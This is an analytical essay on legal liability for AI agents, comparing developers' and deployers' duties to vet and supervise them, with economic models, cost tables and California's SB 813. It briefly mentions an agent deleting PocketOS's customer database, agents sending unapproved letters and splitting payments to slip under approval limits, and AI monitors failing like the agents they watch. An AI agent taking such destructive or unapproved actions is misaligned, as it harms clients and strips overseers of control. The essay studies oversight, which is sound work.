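The control that developers and providers have over an agent is a better reason to put a duty on them than on their customers. If a provider could have prevented the unwanted engagement letter, the law can hold the provider liable for it. Asking law firms to choose well disciplines providers only indirectly, and only if enough firms can tell good providers from bad ones.

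The premise that a deployer can't assess an agent's behaviour is convincing when the agent does something the deployer could not do. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the circularity of having humans monitor "systems designed to improve on human performance". The premise is weaker for client intake, where a lawyer can easily see the main mistake. A firm that couldn't judge a letter would be even less able to judge how a developer trained its model, so it would have to rely on someone else's audit.

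Sharing an audit lowers its cost to each firm. If a thorough audit costs $100,000 and 2,000 firms rely on it, each firm's share is $50. That saving shrinks if every state demands its own version. BSA, a software trade group, warned that California's plan for verifying AI systems could diverge from international standards. But if the auditor of a shared audit misses a bug in the approval setting, all 2,000 firms have the bug and are wrongly assured that the setting works.

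Certainty is valuable to a small firm, which might otherwise give up a useful agent for fear of a lawsuit. But the visitor would then have no claim against a firm that completed its checklist and ignored a month of strange letters in its outbox. A duty of supervision can be just as definite, since "a lawyer approves every engagement letter" is at least as clear a rule as "obtain a current security report".

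### The case for a duty of supervision

Supporters of supervision start from what happens after the purchase:

1. Whether an act causes harm depends on its context and on the agent's permissions.
2. Agents change after the deployer has chosen them.
3. Only the deployer sees the act.

An email that is harmless when a dentist's agent sends it can create professional duties when a law firm's agent does. Gabison and Xian note that providers may resist liability on the related ground that they can't anticipate how customers will use their products. This argument is more persuasive for a general-purpose agent than for a specialised one. A company that sells intake software to law firms knows what an engagement letter is, and it chooses the default settings that many customers will keep.

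Kolt sees a danger in expecting more from specialised products, though doing so may seem right. Well-funded developers might avoid building them, leaving the work to companies with fewer resources and less reliable agents.

Changes to an agent are a good reason for a continuing duty, but they don't show that the duty must be to watch everything the agent does. Requiring notice and a new test would deal with many updates, and one could describe that test as choosing the product again. That requirement would not cover an agent that starts delegating work to other agents. Gabison and Xian think a deployer's fault in that situation is more likely to be negligent supervision than negligent selection.

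The claim that only the deployer sees the act is often false. When the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may have the full record and the deployer only the result. Even seeing the act may not be enough if the agent works too fast for people to follow. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors, but these can fail in the same ways as the agent they monitor, and their presence may lead people to trust that agent too much.

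The premise is easier to defend if limited to the claim that the deployer is usually the only party that can check an agent's act against the deployer's own facts, such as whether a lawyer has accepted the case.

### Hidden quality and hidden action

Economists distinguish two problems that arise when one party to a contract knows more than the other. Adverse selection occurs before the contract, when buyers can't tell good products from bad. Suppose a safe agent costs $120 a month to supply and an unsafe one costs $80. If customers can't tell them apart and will pay only $100 for either, providers of safe agents lose money and may leave the market. Vetting helps because it lets a safe provider prove its quality and charge for it.

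Moral hazard occurs after the parties sign a contract, when one takes less care because the other can't see what it does and bears some of the loss. A provider might switch to a cheaper model. A law firm might stop reading drafts because its contract makes the provider pay for bad letters. Monitoring the agent can reveal the provider's switch, but someone else has to give the firm a reason to monitor.

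Employers partly solve moral hazard among their staff with bonuses, promotions and the threat of dismissal. Kolt explains that these incentives don't carry over to AI agents, because agents don't care about money by default and often fail through incompetence, not disloyalty. Deployers therefore have fewer alternatives to monitoring and narrow permissions than employers do.

A third idea is to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Gabison and Xian use it to support holding providers liable, since users may be unable to find defects and usually can't repair them. But the cheapest precaution varies by failure. Both PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, could have cheaply prevented the deletion of the customer database. When several parties each have a cheap precaution, making one of them pay for all the harm gives the others less reason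 to take theirs.

Kolt would look at each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to repair it. A party's access to safety tests and its power to change the agent's design or operation would be evidence of that ability. This approach avoids a bad incentive in agency law, where less control can mean less liability, so a deployer might benefit from leaving its agent unsupervised.

The firm and the provider can also divide the cost by contract if the law first makes clear who is liable. The visitor is not part of that contract, so unless one of them has to compensate her, they have little financial reason to consider her losses.

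### A model of who should pay

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026), De Chiara, Manna and Singh use a mathematical model to compare making an AI's developer liable with making its operator liable. The operator is an expert who takes advice from the AI, such as a doctor deciding between an established medicine and surgery. The medicine is safe and is worth zero to the doctor. Surgery is worth *V*, but with probability *q* it causes the patient a larger harm, *H*, and damages the doctor's reputation by *d*.

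Events follow in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. The doctor knows the technology's baseline accuracy but can't see what this developer has added.
2. The doctor decides whether to buy the AI, which recommends for or against surgery. With probability *p* the AI is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates, and is right half the time by luck.
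3. The doctor can check the recommendation at a cost of *k*. A check exposes a hallucination with probability *m* and never rejects reliable advice.
4. The doctor chooses a treatment, and the liable party pays for any harm.

The main analysis concerns high-risk activities, for which *q*(*H* + *d*) is greater than *V*, so the doctor shouldn't operate without useful advice. A doctor who has to pay for the harm makes the socially best decisions about checking and surgery, given the AI's accuracy. If checking is effective enough for its cost, the doctor checks a recommendation to operate until accuracy reaches

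(*mD* − *k*) / (*mD* − *k* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*), where *D* = *q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*.

*D* is the expected net loss from operating without advice. For one of their graphs, De Chiara and colleagues set *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. These values make *D* 3.2, and the doctor stops checking the advice once accuracy passes about 89%. Below about 14%, even checked advice isn't good enough to act on.

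Operator liability gives the developer no reason to improve the AI. The developer can't show customers that the AI is more accurate, so it can't charge more for the improvement, and it doesn't pay for the harm. If the developer is liable instead, greater accuracy reduces its expected payments at a rate of *qH*/2, or 3 in this example, where *q* is the probability that surgery is harmful and the half is how often a hallucinating AI recommends it. But the doctor then has only a reputation to lose and, with these numbers, stops checking.

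De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be desirable only if it induces the operator, in their case a doctor, to monitor the AI. If the doctor wouldn't check even when liable, making the developer liable improves accuracy without losing any checks. Under the paper's assumptions about the cost of improving accuracy, operator liability is better by its formulas when baseline accuracy is between roughly 14% and 65%, and developer liability is better above 65%, even though a liable doctor would still check. Below 14%, nobody uses the AI under either rule.

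The best rule may therefore change as AI improves. Better supervision can also reduce the developer's investment in accuracy. Some doctors care enough about their reputation to check the AI's output even when the developer is liable. If those checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer's gain from greater accuracy falls from 3 to 0.6.

Several features of the model limit what it implies for AI agents. The doctor always makes the final decision, whereas an agent may send the letter before anyone decides. The developer is also the provider, and nobody sets permissions. There is only one developer, so the model leaves out competition, and both parties can always afford to pay. The model covers only who pays after harm, not what a regulator should require beforehand.

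De Chiara and colleagues assume that customers can't observe the developer's investment, and this assumption matters most for the choice between the two duties. When they drop it, operator liability produces both the best investment and the best supervision, because customers will pay for accuracy they can see. A reliable audit could give customers that information, so careful selection and liability for supervision may work better together than separately. A certificate that many poor providers can get would help much less.

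### Adding the two checks together

In the invented vetting example, certification reduced failures from 56 to about 37 per 10,000 tasks. Suppose monitoring stops 60% of failures before they do harm, whichever provider the deployer uses. Monitoring alone would then leave 56 × 0.4, or about 22 failures. Certification and monitoring together would leave 37 × 0.4, or about 15.

Both together prevent the most failures, but may not be worth the cost. Suppose vetting costs a deployer $10,000 a year, however much it uses the agent, and monitoring costs 50 cents per task. A large deployer runs 100,000 tasks a year and a small one runs 10,000. The table adds the cost of these checks to the loss from the remaining failures, per 10,000 tasks:

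| Checks | Failures left | Large deployer, $100 loss per failure | Large deployer, $1,000 loss | Small deployer, $1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56 | $5,600 | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Vetting only | 37 | $4,700 | $38,000 | $47,000 |
| Monitoring only | 22 | $7,240 | $27,400 | $27,400 |
| Both | 15 | $7,480 | $20,800 | $29,800 |

Vetting alone is cheapest when failures do little damage, because monitoring costs more than it saves. When each failure costs $1,000, the large deployer does best with both, but the small one does best with monitoring alone because it has fewer tasks over which to spread the cost of vetting. If the small deployer shared an audit with other buyers, monitoring alone would no longer be its best option.

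Failures that escape both checks can also change the ranking. At a loss of $250 per failure, the large deployer's total cost is $9,700 with both checks and $10,250 with vetting alone. If neither check can catch 10 of the 56 failures, such as hidden data leaks, the two checks together leave about 22 failures. Vetting alone then becomes cheaper, at about $11,100 compared with $11,500 with both.

The calculation also assumes that vetting and monitoring catch at least some different failures. If monitoring would have stopped all 19 of the failures that vetting prevents, adding vetting would prevent no further failures. The large deployer would then do best with monitoring alone, even in the middle case of a $1,000 loss per failure.

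All these sums include losses to outsiders. A deployer that doesn't have to compensate anyone will count only its own losses and may do neither check.

### Vetting as a minimum

The law could combine the duties by requiring deployers to vet an agent before using it and still supervise it afterwards. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) suggests a similar approach for company directors who use AI in their own decisions. They should select the system with reasonable care, make sure the question is within its competence, and use its output in good faith. They must also examine the output critically, as they would an expert's advice.

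Petrin thinks most harm from AI can be traced to a company's failure at some stage, including selection, deployment and supervision. A rule that covered only selection would miss failures in deployment and supervision. But a minimum vetting requirement can be wasteful if it ignores the deployer's size. The small deployer in the table would spend $10,000 on vetting to save about $7,600, although a short list of essential questions might cost far less and reveal most of the obvious problems.

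### Certification as a shield

Lawmakers can reward vetting instead of requiring it. A safe harbour may protect a certified party from liability altogether, while a rebuttable presumption treats the party as careful until someone produces evidence that it was not.

California considered both choice and conduct in SB 813. The March 2025 version would have let private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), describes a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and deploys the vehicles anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family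 could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

The committee feared that deployers would avoid looking for dangers, because what they found might be used to show intent. In the numerical example, a deployer with complete immunity would have little financial reason to go beyond vetting, so failures would stay at about 37 instead of falling to 15. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

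The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model or application had taken due care, and deployers would no longer have benefited. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Since people who sue for negligence already have to prove a lack of care, the presumption might have made little difference in many cases. Consumer lawyers who opposed the original bill argued that companies could already tell a court that they had complied with good standards.

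In October 2025 Fathom still planned to offer companies some legal protection, though of a different kind, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, but the official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), mentions no defence or presumption. The law requires a state agency to take steps by January 2028 towards selecting and regulating the organisations that will assess AI systems. Newsom also signed a bill creating a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. A draft bill in Ohio does include a presumption, for developers who complete independent verification, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal.

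Colorado's original AI act of 2024, by contrast, would have presumed that a deployer was careful if it met the act's own requirements, including the yearly reviews. The presumption would therefore have rewarded the deployer's continuing work and not just the purchase of a certified product. It would have applied only in cases brought by the state's attorney general, and Colorado dropped it when it replaced the act in 2026.

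Rewarding supervision can also cause problems. De Chiara and colleagues consider a rule under which the operator is liable unless it checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. They find that operators check too much under this rule, sometimes only to shift liability. If a court can't verify what a check revealed, a doctor with little reputation at stake might find a hallucination and operate anyway. Similarly, a law firm's log could record that a lawyer opened every letter but not whether anyone acted on the mistakes. A presumption based on monitoring would need evidence of what the reviewer found and did.

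### Duties that grow with autonomy and irreversibility

A graded duty requires more supervision when an agent acts with less human involvement or when its acts are harder to undo. A law firm might check a sample of the agent's internal summaries, receive alerts when appointments change, and require approval before any engagement letter goes out. This reserves the most labor-intensive review for acts where a failure would do the most harm.

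How much supervision an agent needs should be judged by whether its actions can be reversed and how much could be lost, as well as by its autonomy. An agent that rearranges a calendar all day without asking anyone is highly autonomous but can do little lasting damage, while one that waits for a quick click before sending a payment could still lose money that nobody can recover.

Petrin argues against general strict liability for AI because the risks vary widely between uses, which supports this approach. The analysis of low-risk activities by De Chiara and colleagues also supports it. In their analysis, the doctor does not check a recommendation to go ahead before following it, whoever is liable, and a rule that shields doctors from liability if they check can lead them to check only for that protection.

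Grading also gives deployers a reason to argue about which category an act belongs in. A firm might call an engagement letter reversible because it can send an apology later. An agent with a $1,000 limit on unapproved payments could make twenty payments of $900 without approval. Lawmakers can reduce these problems by naming some acts that always need approval and by applying limits to a whole workflow rather than to each step.

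### A provider's duty to make monitoring possible

Supervision depends on the product's design, so lawmakers could also require providers to make monitoring possible. Kolt discusses proposals for logs, continuous tracking, and identifiers that reveal when an AI agent is involved. AI agents are easier to monitor than employees in one respect, because developers can build them to record their activities automatically.

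Such a duty would suit the least-cost principle, since a provider can build one approval step for all its customers. But a provider could comply by handing over millions of lines of data that no lawyer can read. A better test would be whether a competent deployer can use the records for a specific task, such as finding every letter sent without approval. The provider would also need to offer a way to hold back unapproved letters.

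This duty would also make it easier to choose a provider, because a law firm could ask for a demonstration of the approval step and the logs before buying. A firm that then never used them would find it harder to blame the provider.

### Deployers as blame-takers

Some deployers object that a duty of supervision makes them take the blame for systems they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A three-lawyer firm, for example, may have to accept the provider's standard contract, automatic updates and limited logs. If the firm must also answer for everything the agent does, it pays for the provider's mistakes while the provider keeps its fees.

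If the law excused every deployer that lacks control, firms would benefit from having less control, which is the incentive Kolt warns about. A better response is to limit the duty of supervision to precautions the deployer could reasonably take, including not giving an agent a dangerous permission. The law could let the visitor claim from the firm she dealt with, and let the firm recover its loss from the provider if a bug or missing control caused the letter. This works only if the firm's contract with the provider can't remove the firm's claim and the provider can afford to pay.

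The objection is much stronger for an individual employee than for a firm. A partner who decides to use the agent can forbid it to send letters, and shares in the money it saves. An employee told to approve 200 drafts a day may lack both the time to read them properly and the authority to stop the agent. Penalties for poor supervision should therefore fall mainly on the firm that designed the job.
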